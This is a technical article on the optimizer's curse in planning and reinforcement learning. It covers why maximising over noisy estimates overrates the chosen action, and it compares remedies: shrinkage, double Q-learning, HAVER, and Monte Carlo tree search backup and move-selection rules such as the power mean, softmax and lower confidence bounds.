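A planner can treat chance correctly, average its rollouts and have an unbiased score for every action, and still overrate the action it picks. (An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true value.) The top action usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because its errors happened to raise its score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which discusses business decisions where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

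The proof takes a few lines. Let $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$ be the true values of the actions and $X_1, \dots, X_n$ their unbiased estimates. Call the action with the highest estimate $i^*$ and the action with the highest true value $b$. Whatever the errors are, $X_{i^*} \ge X_b$, since $i^*$ has the top score. Taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i X_i\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[X_b] \;=\; \mu_b \;=\; \max_i \mu_i.$$

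The chosen action cannot be truly better than $b$, so $\mu_{i^*} \le \mu_b$, and therefore $\mathbb{E}[X_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*}] \ge 0$ as well. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, calls this quantity the regret or disappointment. It is the gap between what the planner expected and what it gets, and it is zero only if the best action is certain to get the highest score.

Sampling noise is enough to cause the curse, and model error adds to it when it differs from action to action.

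### How far the top score overshoots

Suppose $n$ actions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the top score exceeds the true value by the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. No simple formula exists for this number, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares ways of computing it and tabulates it for up to 200 draws.

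| Number of actions | Average excess of the top score | Upper bound $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

When the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of 1, the overestimate is $\sigma$ times as large. If a driver estimates the travel times of ten equally fast routes, with a typical error of 10 minutes each, and picks the one that looks fastest, the driver will on average underestimate its travel time by 15 minutes.

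The excess grows slowly, and a short argument that 苏 (2025), in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables*, sets out shows why. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the errors. For any $t > 0$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i z_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t \max_i z_i}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t z_i}\right] \;=\; n\,e^{t^2/2}.$$

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second replaces the largest of $n$ positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_i z_i] \le \frac{\ln n}{t} + \frac{t}{2}$. Setting $t = \sqrt{2 \ln n}$ minimizes the right-hand side and gives the bound in the table.

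The excess grows slowly with the number of options, but it can still be large when there are many options and little data on each. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, simulated a website that shows 1,000 advertisements to 100 visitors each. Every advertisement had a true click rate of 50%, but the best observed rate was more than 15 percentage points too high. This is consistent with the table, since the standard error of each rate is 5 points and $3.24 \times 5 \approx 16$. The excess can be larger when the errors are not normal. For $n$ estimates with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the general upper limit is $\sigma\sqrt{n-1}$. For ten actions, this limit is $3\sigma$, compared with an excess of $1.54\sigma$ for normal errors.

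### Inflated scores and wrong choices

If all the actions really are equally good, the planner loses nothing by picking a lucky one. It only expects too much. To see when the curse costs reward, split the disappointment into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*}] \;=\; \bigl(\mathbb{E}[X_{i^*}] - \mu_b\bigr) \;+\; \bigl(\mu_b - \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}]\bigr).$$

The first part is how far the top score exceeds the value of the best action. The second is the reward the planner loses by sometimes choosing another action.

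Smith and Winkler worked out an example with three options whose true values are $-\Delta$, $0$ and $\Delta$, each measured with unit noise. They published a correction in 2007 because a simulation error had made the disappointments too small. The original figures turn out to match only the first part of the disappointment, so the two sets of figures together show how the disappointment splits.

| Separation $\Delta$ | Picks the best option | Top score minus best true value | Reward lost | Total disappointment |
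|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all equal | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The planner loses most when the options differ by a little less than the noise, because a mistake loses less when the difference is smaller and mistakes are rare when it is larger. The overestimate is a poor guide to the loss, since it is greatest in the first row, where the choice of option makes no difference.

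Errors that all the actions share do not affect the ranking. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing an oil field that all rely on one estimate of how much oil there is. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but the order stays the same. In another of their examples, two options are equally good, and an analyst is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the analyst overrates at least one option 75% of the time, and then picks an overrated one. If both errors always have the same sign, the top score is too high half the time and too low half the time, so it is right on average. A planner can create some of this correlation by testing every action on the same sampled futures.

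### One known action against ten noisy ones

The damage is much greater when the noise is unequal. Suppose a planner knows that one action is worth 1. Ten others are worth 0, but their scores have noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each worthless action scores below 1 with probability 0.841, so all ten do with probability $0.841^{10} \approx 0.18$. The planner therefore picks a worthless action about 82% of the time. The winning score averages about 1.59, while the chosen action is worth 0.18 on average.

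Each of these scores is unbiased, but the planner wrongly treats a precise score of 1 and a noisy score of 1.5 as equally reliable. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu showing that picking the top performer can be predictably wrong when reliability varies enough between options. Planners often face such uneven reliability because a search gives some actions thousands of rollouts and others only a few.

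In this example, quadrupling the number of rollouts halves the noise, and the known action then loses about 21% of the time. With sixteen times the original number, it loses about once in 3,000 decisions. Extra rollouts reduce sampling noise but not model error.

### Shrinking the noisy scores

Instead of drawing more rollouts, the planner can discount the scores it has. Suppose it believes, before seeing any results, that the values of actions are spread around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$. If both this prior and the errors are normal, Bayes' rule turns a score $x$ with noise $\sigma$ into

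$$\hat{x} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - m).$$

This is the posterior mean, the expected true value given the score. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage because it pulls each score toward $m$, and pulls noisy scores further. With $m = 0$ and $\tau = \sigma = 1$, it halves the ten noisy scores and leaves the known action at 1. A worthless action now needs a raw score above 2 to win, so the known action loses about 21% of the time, the same rate as with four times as many rollouts. The average reward rises from 0.18 to 0.79.

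Smith and Winkler recommend ranking actions by their posterior means, and they prove that this removes the optimizer's curse. Each posterior mean is by definition the expected true value of its action given all the results, and this holds for whichever action ranks first. On average, the top action's true value therefore equals its posterior mean. If every action has the same noise and the same prior, shrinkage lowers the top score and makes it a better estimate, but the ranking is unchanged, so the planner still chooses the same action.

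The proof assumes that the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where such a prior would come from. Suppose one of the ten noisy actions is worth 1.5. Its score beats the known action's 69% of the time before shrinkage, but only 31% of the time after shrinkage halves it. Shrinkage therefore protects the planner from worthless actions but also makes it more likely to miss a good one. Extra rollouts avoid this drawback. With sixteen times as many rollouts and no shrinkage, the better action's score is higher than the known action's 98% of the time.

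A prior that looks neutral can still be optimistic. Van Hasselt's 2013 paper considers two actions that each pay 1 with a probability of one half, and otherwise 0, with two samples of each. A uniform prior treats every success probability as equally likely. The resulting Bayesian estimate of the best action's value averages 0.658, although the truth is 0.5, because a planner that expects a wide range of values also expects the better of two actions to be good. (The paper puts the average of the plain maximum at 21/32, about 0.656, and concludes that the prior makes the bias worse. Enumerating the possible samples gives 11/16, about 0.688, so the prior helps slightly.)

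One way to choose the prior is to estimate it from the scores themselves, which is called empirical Bayes. If scores vary more than their noise explains, the extra variation must come from real differences between actions. Chen (2022) warns that the textbook version assumes the precision of an estimate is unrelated to the true value. This assumption often fails in economic data, and shrinkage can then lead to worse decisions. Tree search violates the assumption by design, since it gives more rollouts to actions that look good. An action with few visits is therefore likely to be worse than average, and pulling its score toward the average of all actions makes it look better than it is.

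*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) offers a more flexible prior for analysing large numbers of experiments. It combines one overall scale $\tau$ with a separate factor $\lambda_i$ for each experiment, so it can shrink some results more than others. The analyst still has to choose the two parameters that control how much these factors vary.

### Q-learning and the double estimator

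Researchers in reinforcement learning met the same bias inside a learning rule. Q-learning estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action from experience. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The maximum is over estimates, so it tends to be too high, and the rule then copies the excess into the value of the earlier state. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) traced failures of Q-learning with neural networks to this step. It modelled the network's errors as uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. With $n$ equally good actions, the maximum is too high by $\varepsilon\frac{n-1}{n+1}$ on average, which is two thirds of $\varepsilon$ for five actions.

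They expected the problem to be worse in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in games, where few are. In their simulated robot task, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and no return could exceed 1, but some networks overestimated values by 10 or more.

In 2010, van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed a remedy called the double estimator. It splits the samples of each action at random into halves A and B, uses half A to pick the best-looking action $a^*$, and reports that action's average in half B. The luck that made $a^*$ win in half A has no influence on half B, so the reported score is unbiased for the action picked. Averaged over repetitions, it equals

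$$\sum_j P(a^* = j)\,\mu_j \;\le\; \max_j \mu_j.$$

The left side is a weighted average of true values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If half A ever picks an inferior action, the double estimator underestimates the best action's value.

This bias can be larger than the one it replaces. In the example with one known action and ten noisy ones, using half the samples raises the noise from 1 to 1.41. The action that scores highest in half A is then worthless about 94% of the time, and the reported value averages 0.06. The best action is worth 1, so the double estimator is too low by 0.94, while the plain maximum was too high by 0.59. A planner can swap the roles of the halves and average the two answers. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) notes that this reduces the variance. The underestimate remains because both answers have it.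 Splitting also doesn't remove model error, since both halves come from the same model.

Double Q-learning keeps two tables of values. Each update changes one table, using it to choose the next action and the other table to value that action. Van Hasselt tested it on roulette, with 170 bets that lose about 5 cents per dollar on average and one option to walk away with $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, ordinary Q-learning with its simplest learning rate valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Inflating all the bets almost equally would be harmless if the player had to bet, but walking away involves no chance, so its value stayed at $0 and it looked like the worst option. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner than ordinary Q-learning.

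In a second test, an agent crossed a small grid and received −12 or +10 at random for each step. Double Q-learning found clearly better routes than Q-learning, although after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting position's value was hardly more accurate. Its errors distorted the ranking of actions less.

Van Hasselt distinguishes this bias from deliberate optimism about untried actions, such as the selection bonus in tree search. That bonus shrinks as an action is tried more often, but the value estimates for roulette were still far too high after 100,000 trials.

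### Choosing between the biases

No estimator of the highest true value is unbiased in every case, even for two actions with normal noise. This is because the true maximum has a kink where two actions tie, and the average of any estimate based on noisy samples changes too smoothly to match it. A builder therefore has to choose which kind of error to accept. In the 2013 paper, van Hasselt compared the plain maximum with several forms of sample splitting on advertisements whose click rates ranged from 2% to 5%, with 300,000 visitors in total. The plain maximum was the most accurate with 30 advertisements and the least accurate with 3,000. He suggests computing both kinds of estimate and trusting them more when they agree.

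Nguyen, Barrett and Jun (2025), in *HAVER*, bound the total error instead of only the direction of the bias. Their method, whose name is short for "head averaging", has three steps:

1. For each action, subtract a margin from its mean score. The margin is wider for actions with fewer samples. The action with the highest result becomes the pivot.
2. Keep every action whose mean is at least the pivot's reduced score, unless its margin is more than one and a half times the pivot's.
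3. Average the means of the remaining actions, weighted by their numbers of samples.

The first step stops a poorly sampled action from winning by luck, and the last averages out noise among actions whose estimates are too close to distinguish. Nguyen and colleagues compare the result with an oracle that is given the best action and returns that action's sample mean. If the best action has $N_1$ samples, the oracle's mean squared error is proportional to $1/N_1$. HAVER matches this up to logarithmic factors, even when other actions have far fewer samples. The plain maximum does not, because a single poorly sampled action can inflate it. If $K^*$ actions tie for best and each has $N$ samples, with $N$ large enough, HAVER's error falls to about $1/(K^*N)$, which is lower than the oracle's.

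In simulations with 50 advertisements, HAVER had a lower mean squared error than the plain maximum and the double estimator at every sample size. The researchers also used it for backup in a tree search on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. The search earned more reward with HAVER than with the maximum or the ordinary average for every number of simulations they tried. But the moves in this version were deterministic, so the test did not involve chance nodes.

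The theory assumes independent samples from fixed distributions and a known noise level. Values in a search or in Q-learning change as learning proceeds, and Nguyen and colleagues leave that case to future work. The theorem's margins are also wide. For 50 actions with 500 samples each, the margin is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of a single sample. The click rates of the 50 advertisements differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, and a single click-or-no-click result has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so at that setting all 50 would normally pass the second step. HAVER would then be close to a plain average over all the actions, which works well when their values are nearly equal but underrates the best action when they are not.

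## Passing values up the tree and choosing the move

The planner compares actions at every decision node, including nodes it may never reach. The true value of a decision node is the value of its best action, since the planner can take that action if it gets there. At an opponent's node, it is the value of the opponent's best reply. The search has only noisy estimates of each action's value, and the backup rule must turn them into one number to pass to the node above.

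As before, $Q(s,a)$ is an action's mean result and $N(s,a)$ its visit count. Writing $N(s)$ for the visits to all actions at node $s$ together, the two classic rules are

$$V_{\text{mean}}(s) = \sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}\,Q(s,a), \qquad V_{\max}(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

Suppose a planner can stop now for a sure reward or continue to a node with the two actions used earlier. Action 1 gives 10 or −10 with equal chance, and action 2 gives 6 or 4. Continuing is worth 5, because the planner will then take action 2. If the search tries each action twice, the mean of all four returns is 2.5 on average, because half of the visits went to an action the planner would never choose. The maximum of the two actions' average returns is 6.25 on average, because both rollouts of action 1 return 10 in one case out of four, and otherwise action 2 has the higher average, with an expected value of 5. On average,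 the mean therefore wrongly favors stopping when stopping gives 4, and the maximum wrongly favors continuing when stopping gives 6.

Both errors shrink as the search gives more of its visits to the better action. The table shows the average backed-up value when visit counts are fixed in advance.

| Visits to action 1 | Visits to action 2 | Mean | Maximum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 5 |
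| 4 | 12 | 3.75 | 5.34 | 5 |
| 8 | 72 | 4.50 | 5.10 | 5 |

Using the mean underestimates a node's value by an amount that depends on the share of visits spent on worse actions, while using the maximum overestimates it because of the optimizer's curse. In a deep tree this overestimation can happen repeatedly, because an inflated value at one node is more likely to be chosen as the maximum at the node above.

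### Coulom's measurements in Go

In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), Coulom measured both errors in Crazy Stone, a program that played Go on a 9×9 board. Coulom ran a long search on each of 1,500 positions from the program's games against itself and recorded the estimated value every time the number of simulations doubled. The error of a rule after $S$ simulations was the difference between its value and a reference value after $2S$. The table gives the average error in points of the final score, with the root mean squared error in brackets.

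| Simulations | Mean | Maximum | "Mix" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.3 (6.4) | +37.0 (41.7) | −1.4 (5.3) |
| 1,024 | −4.9 (6.3) | +7.9 (9.5) | +0.1 (3.1) |
| 8,192 | −0.6 (2.2) | +1.5 (2.8) | +0.3 (1.9) |
| 65,536 | −0.5 (2.0) | +0.2 (1.8) | 0.0 (1.7) |

With 128 simulations, taking the maximum overrated positions by nearly half the board. A position can have dozens of legal moves, so most of them had only a rollout or two, and the move that looked best was usually just the one with the luckiest rollouts. Taking the maximum became the more accurate of the two classic rules only at around 65,000 simulations.

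Coulom also tried a "robust maximum", which backs up the value of the most visited move. It was only slightly better than the plain maximum at 128 simulations, when no move had many visits. The rule that Crazy Stone used, called Mix, blends the robust maximum with the mean. In most cases it computes

$$V = \frac{N_b\,Q_b + w\,V_{\text{mean}}}{N_b + w},$$

where $Q_b$ and $N_b$ are the value and visits of the leading move. The weight $w$ is 162 at first and grows in proportion to the simulations once there are more than 1,296 of them. A leading move with 100 visits therefore gets 38% of the weight. If it has 8,000 of 10,000 visits, it gets about 86%.

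Mix had the lowest error, or tied for it, at every number of simulations. The comparison somewhat favours Mix, because Coulom tuned its formula on data of this kind and used Mix to compute the reference values. Crazy Stone later won a tournament using Mix, but Coulom attributed much of that to luck because there were only six rounds.

### Optimism in the selection formula

The mean works at all only because the search steers its visits toward good actions. The standard version of the method, UCT (short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), selects at each decision node the action with the highest value of

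$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

The second term is the bonus. Its parts work as follows:

- $N(s,a)$, in the denominator, shrinks the bonus each time the search tries the action.
- $\ln N(s)$ slowly raises the bonus of actions that the search is neglecting, so none is dropped for good.
- $C$ sets the size of the bonus. The textbook value is $\sqrt{2}$ for rewards between 0 and 1, and builders often tune it.

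This score is deliberately optimistic, but the optimism only affects where the next simulation goes. The search never adds the bonus to the stored average. If an action scores well only because the search has hardly tried it, the bonus makes the search visit it more, and those visits correct the estimate.

In the example, the mean backup approaches the value of the better action as visits accumulate. If the rewards are rescaled so that −10 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, action 1 is worth 0.5 and action 2 is worth 0.75. If the averages stay at these values, action 1 receives about 25 of the first 100 visits, 214 of the first 10,000 and 424 of the first million. The bonus on action 2 falls from 0.35 to 0.04 and then to 0.005. In the original units, the mean backup rises from about 3.7 to 4.9 and then to almost exactly 5. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an average over actions does not generally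 converge to the value of the best action, but does in UCT because the best action eventually receives nearly all the visits.

An inflated maximum in the backup enters the node's stored value, influences the choice at every node above it, and can decide the final move. The selection bonus, by contrast, can make the backed-up value too pessimistic for a while, because the mean includes the results of every bad action the bonus caused the search to try.

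Programs descended from AlphaZero use a related formula. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) gives the version in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program:

$$Q(s,a) + \frac{c\,\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}\,P(s,a).$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is the probability that a neural network assigns to the move before any search, and $c$ grows slowly with the number of visits. A move with a high probability gets a large bonus at first. A good move with a probability near zero may get almost no visits in a short search.

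Coulom distinguishes the root from the rest of the tree. At the root, the planner is trying to find the better move, so it should sample two equally noisy moves equally often. Inside the tree, it needs an accurate estimate of each node's value, so the better move should get more of the simulations.

### The power mean

Several later rules put the backed-up value between the mean and the maximum. Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, propose Power-UCT, which replaces the average at a decision node with a power mean weighted by visits:

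$$V_p(s) = \left(\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}\,Q(s,a)^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ the power mean is the ordinary mean, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. The values must not be negative, so rewards may need rescaling first. At chance nodes, Power-UCT still uses the ordinary mean, so it does not treat random outcomes as if the agent could choose them.

Suppose action 1 has four visits, and action 2 has twelve visits and an average of 5. The table gives the backed-up value, in the original units, for two cases. In the first, action 1's average is correct. In the second, all four of its rollouts happened to return 10, which has a 1 in 16 chance. The true value is 5 in both cases.

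| Rule | Action 1 averages 0 | Action 1 averages 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ($p=1$) | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| $p=2$ | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| $p=10$ | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 10.0 |

With $p=10$, the rule removes most of the mean's underestimate, and the visit weights still limit the influence of a rarely tried action whose value estimate is high by chance.

Dam and colleagues tested the rule on a slippery version of the grid game FrozenLake, where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. With 262,144 simulations per move, Power-UCT with $p=2.2$ reached the goal in 81% of runs, compared with 69% using either the mean or the maximum. The differences were larger in a version of Pac-Man where the player sees only the nearby part of the maze and ghosts move partly at random. The table gives average scores for this game.

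| Rule in the Pac-Man game | 1,024 simulations | 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Power mean, $p=10$ | 29.1 | 53.3 |
| Maximum | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| MENTS (softmax) | 54.1 | 51.0 |

The maximum scored less than half as much as the mean, and using 64 times as many simulations made no difference. One likely reason is that a route with few rollouts looks safe if no ghost happened to appear in them, and a growing tree keeps adding such routes. The power mean helped only after many simulations.

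In a third task, copying characters with 200 possible actions at each step, the power mean with $p=3$ scored 36.0 out of 40 after 8,192 simulations, while the mean scored 24.5. The best $p$ differed between tasks (2.2, 3 and 10), and the researchers found it by raising $p$ until performance began to fall. The gain is likely to be smaller when $p$ cannot be tuned this way.

### What the convergence proof assumes

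Dam and colleagues argue that Power-UCT converges to the optimal value for any finite $p$. They assume that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that the expected value of each action settles down as the search goes on, and that the estimates stay close to their expectations with high probability. For a tree of depth $D$ with $K$ actions per node, their bound on the bias after $n$ simulations is of order

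$$KD\left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^{1/p} + K^D\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{1/p}.$$

This bound gets weaker as $p$ grows. Halving the second term takes twice as many simulations when $p=1$ and 1,024 times as many when $p=10$. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the faster learning seen in the experiments.

One supporting theorem, that the power mean of many independent payoffs with a common mean $\mu$ converges to $\mu$, is also false as printed. If payoffs are 0.2 or 1 with equal probability, then $\mu = 0.6$, but the power mean with $p=2$ converges to $\sqrt{(0.04+1)/2} \approx 0.72$. The proof loses a factor of $t$ when it replaces the power mean with the ordinary mean plus a constant. The algorithm may well converge anyway, because it uses the ordinary mean for individual rollouts and the power mean only across actions. Once nearly all visits go to one action, the power mean is close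 to that action's value for any finite $p$.

### Softmax and other entropy-based backups

MENTS, the fourth method in the Pac-Man comparison, backs up a "softmax" of the action values:

$$V_\tau(s) = \tau \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the lower-valued actions count. The formula is the solution to a slightly different planning problem,

$$V_\tau(s) = \max_\pi \left[\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a) + \tau H(\pi)\right],$$

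in which the planner chooses a probability $\pi(a)$ for each action and earns a bonus for its entropy $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, a measure of how evenly it spreads those probabilities. The bonus encourages exploration, but it also raises the backed-up value. With $K$ actions, $V_\tau$ lies between the maximum and the maximum plus $\tau \ln K$, so it exceeds the true value even when every $Q$ is exact. For the two actions worth 0 and 5, it is 5.01 at $\tau = 1$ and 6.57 at $\tau = 5$. More simulations do not remove this excess, although lowering $\tau$ does.

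Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that a family of such rules converges exponentially fast, while UCT converges at a polynomial rate. The theorem concerns convergence to the value with the bonus included, so a search can quickly reach an estimate that is somewhat too high. This fits the FrozenLake results, where MENTS succeeded more often than the power mean with 4,096 simulations (28% compared with 12%) but less often with 262,144 (74% compared with 81%).

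One member of the family uses the Tsallis entropy, $H(\pi) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sum_a \pi(a)^2\right)$, which lets the planner give poor actions a probability of exactly zero. For the actions worth 0 and 5, the backed-up value is exactly 5 for any $\tau$ up to 5. This version did best in the 2022 paper's tests on Atari games, though those games involve little randomness. *Bayesian optimization for backpropagation in Monte-Carlo tree search* (Li and Lim, 2020) uses an automatic search to find the backup function that works best.

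### Mixing returns with maxima

A different compromise mixes the result of each rollout with the best value already stored at the nodes it passed through. Khandelwal, Liebman and colleagues (2016), in *On the Analysis of Complex Backup Strategies in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, call it MaxMCTS($\lambda$). As the search carries a return $q$ up the tree, it updates the average of the action taken at each node and then replaces $q$ with

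$$q \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\max_{a'} Q(s,a') + \lambda q.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary averaging, and with $\lambda = 0$ only the best stored value is passed up. Suppose a rollout takes action 1 and returns −10 at a node where action 2 averages 5. The node above receives −10 with $\lambda = 1$, 5 with $\lambda = 0$, and −1 with $\lambda = 0.4$. A lower $\lambda$ therefore reduces the effect of a bad exploratory move on the values further up the tree.

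Khandelwal and colleagues compared the rules on twelve problems from the International Planning Competition, with 10,000 simulations before each action. The best mixture did significantly better than averaging on four of the problems.

| Problem | Averaging | Best mixture | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | −109.7 | −84.0 | 0 |
| Recon | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Triangle Tireworld | 40.8 | 65.9 | 0.7 |
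| Academic Advising | −131.9 | −127.8 | 0.7 |

On the other eight, averaging did about as well as any mixture. A badly chosen $\lambda$ typically gave the worst result of all the methods. A variant that derives the weights from the discount factor instead of using $\lambda$ was significantly better than averaging on three problems and never significantly worse. The choice of rule changed computing time by less than 10%.

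To isolate the effect of the backup, the researchers had the search try all actions equally often. This put averaging at a disadvantage, because the share of visits spent on bad actions never fell. But even with UCT's selection formula and a tuned constant, averaging did no better on Elevators, and on Recon it still did worse than a mixture that used equal sampling.

A grid world shows when each rule performs better. The agent receives a reward of -1 per step and 100 at the goal, and it moves in the intended direction 92.5% of the time. The researchers then added barriers that end the episode with a reward of 0.

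| Barriers | Averaging ($\lambda=1$) | $\lambda = 0.4$ | Maximum ($\lambda=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 85.1 | 79.8 |
| 9 | −1.3 | 62.2 | 67.0 |
| 15 | −2.2 | 24.1 | 31.8 |

On the open grid, many routes reach the goal, so averaging gives reliable values, while taking the maximum sometimes selects a poor route. With barriers, most simulated routes fail, and in the average their results outweigh those of the few that succeed. The final score of about −2 suggests that the averaging agent learned to walk into a nearby barrier to avoid further step penalties.

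The mean is a poor guide when good continuations exist but are rare. Using the maximum instead works poorly when rare good results are mostly luck. The maximum did badly in the Pac-Man game, where chance can kill the player, while the grid world is only mildly random.

### Choosing the move to play

When time runs out, the planner must pick a move at the root. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) describes two common rules: play the move with the most visits, or play the one with the highest average value. Power-UCT and the planners of Khandelwal and colleagues play the highest-valued move. Leela Chess Zero and the programs in *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) play the most visited one.

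Choosing the move with the highest value is risky because a few lucky simulations can put a move in the lead. Luck has less effect on visit counts, since the search simulates a lucky move further and keeps doing so only if its average stays high. In a game analysed in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025), the program played a move with 4,922 visits over one that had a win probability 0.02% higher but fewer visits. The visit count was the better evidence because the difference in win probability was so small.

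Visit counts are slow to reflect new results, though. Suppose a move has 6,000 of 10,000 visits when the search discovers that it loses, and the runner-up has 3,000. The runner-up needs more than 3,000 further simulations to overtake it, but the first move's average value may fall below the runner-up's much sooner. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) therefore compares the values of the two most visited moves and gives the second an extra chance of selection if its value is higher.

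It is hard to show that such corrections win games. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) compares choosing moves by visits alone with choosing them by visits and values together. With 800 simulations per move, the combined rule won 51 games, lost 48 and drew one, a gain of 10 ± 69 Elo points. On the Elo rating scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. The combined rule looked better with 1,600 simulations and worse with 2,400, again within the margins of error.

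A third option is to play the move with the highest lower confidence bound,

$$L(a) = Q(a) - z\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{N(a)}},$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of single results and $z$ sets how cautious the rule is. Suppose each simulation ends in a win (1) or a loss (0), so that $\sigma_a$ is about 0.5, and let $z=2$. Move A has 900 visits and an average of 0.52, and move B has 25 visits and an average of 0.60. Their lower bounds are 0.49 and 0.40, so the rule plays A, as the visit count would. If B later has 400 visits and an average of 0.58, its bound rises to 0.53. The rule now plays B, while the visit count still favours A.

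The Go program Leela Zero adopted lower bounds in version 0.17, whose release notes list them as an improvement to move selection without saying how much they help. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the Go program KataGo, reports using the rule in test matches "to improve match strength". The release notes for KataGo 1.12.0 describe a smoother form of the rule as giving a "mild strength improvement" when there are few visits. These statements are experienced developers' judgements and don't measure the rule's effect in Elo points.

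The formula also treats simulations as independent draws from one distribution. Coulom notes that this is wrong in a tree search, where a move's results change as the tree below it grows. A move may look bad until the search finds a strong follow-up, so its true value can lie well outside the calculated bounds.

A lower bound also cannot correct a faulty evaluation. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested the program on Go endgames that an exact solver can solve. In one problem with a single winning move, almost all visits went to a losing move after about 25,600 simulations, and the lower bound of every move stayed below 0.4. In another, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 simulations but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. The losing moves had high values and high lower bounds throughout, and the one it switched to gained visits as the search grew.

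## Searching with a learned value function

As KataGo's switch to a losing move showed, more search can make an evaluation error worse. In planners with a learned value function, the reason lies in how that function is trained. It learns from the states an agent visited, so it is most accurate near the agent's usual path, but search also explores what follows the actions the agent normally avoids. The damage then happens in four steps:

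1. The search simulates actions that the agent rarely took in training and reaches states that the value function has seldom or never seen. This mismatch between the training data and later use is called distribution shift.
2. The value function still returns a number for each of these states, but its errors are larger there, in both directions.
3. The search takes the maximum over the states it reached, which favours those with the largest positive errors.
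4. The agent carries out the action that leads there. During training a bad result would have lowered the estimate, but a finished agent no longer learns, so it repeats the mistake.

This resembles the earlier case of one known action against ten noisy ones, except that extra rollouts helped there. Here, a neural network gives the same wrong value every time the search visits a state, and a bigger tree adds more states whose values it may overestimate. Exact simulation guarantees that the planner reaches the right state, but it does not solve the problem because the value function must still estimate that state's value.

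Planners that learn both a value function and a transition model have two kinds of model error. Value error is a wrong estimate of a state's worth, and transition error is a wrong prediction of the next state or reward.

### Exact simulation, lower scores

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, removed transition error altogether by searching in an exact Atari emulator. They took publicly available Rainbow agents, which had learned from 50 million frames and normally play without search, by choosing the action with the highest learned value. The search tried every sequence of $d$ actions, scored each by

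$$\sum_{t=0}^{d-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^d V(s_d),$$

and played the first action of the best one. The rewards $r_t$ and the final state $s_d$ were exact, and only the value $V$ came from the agent's network.

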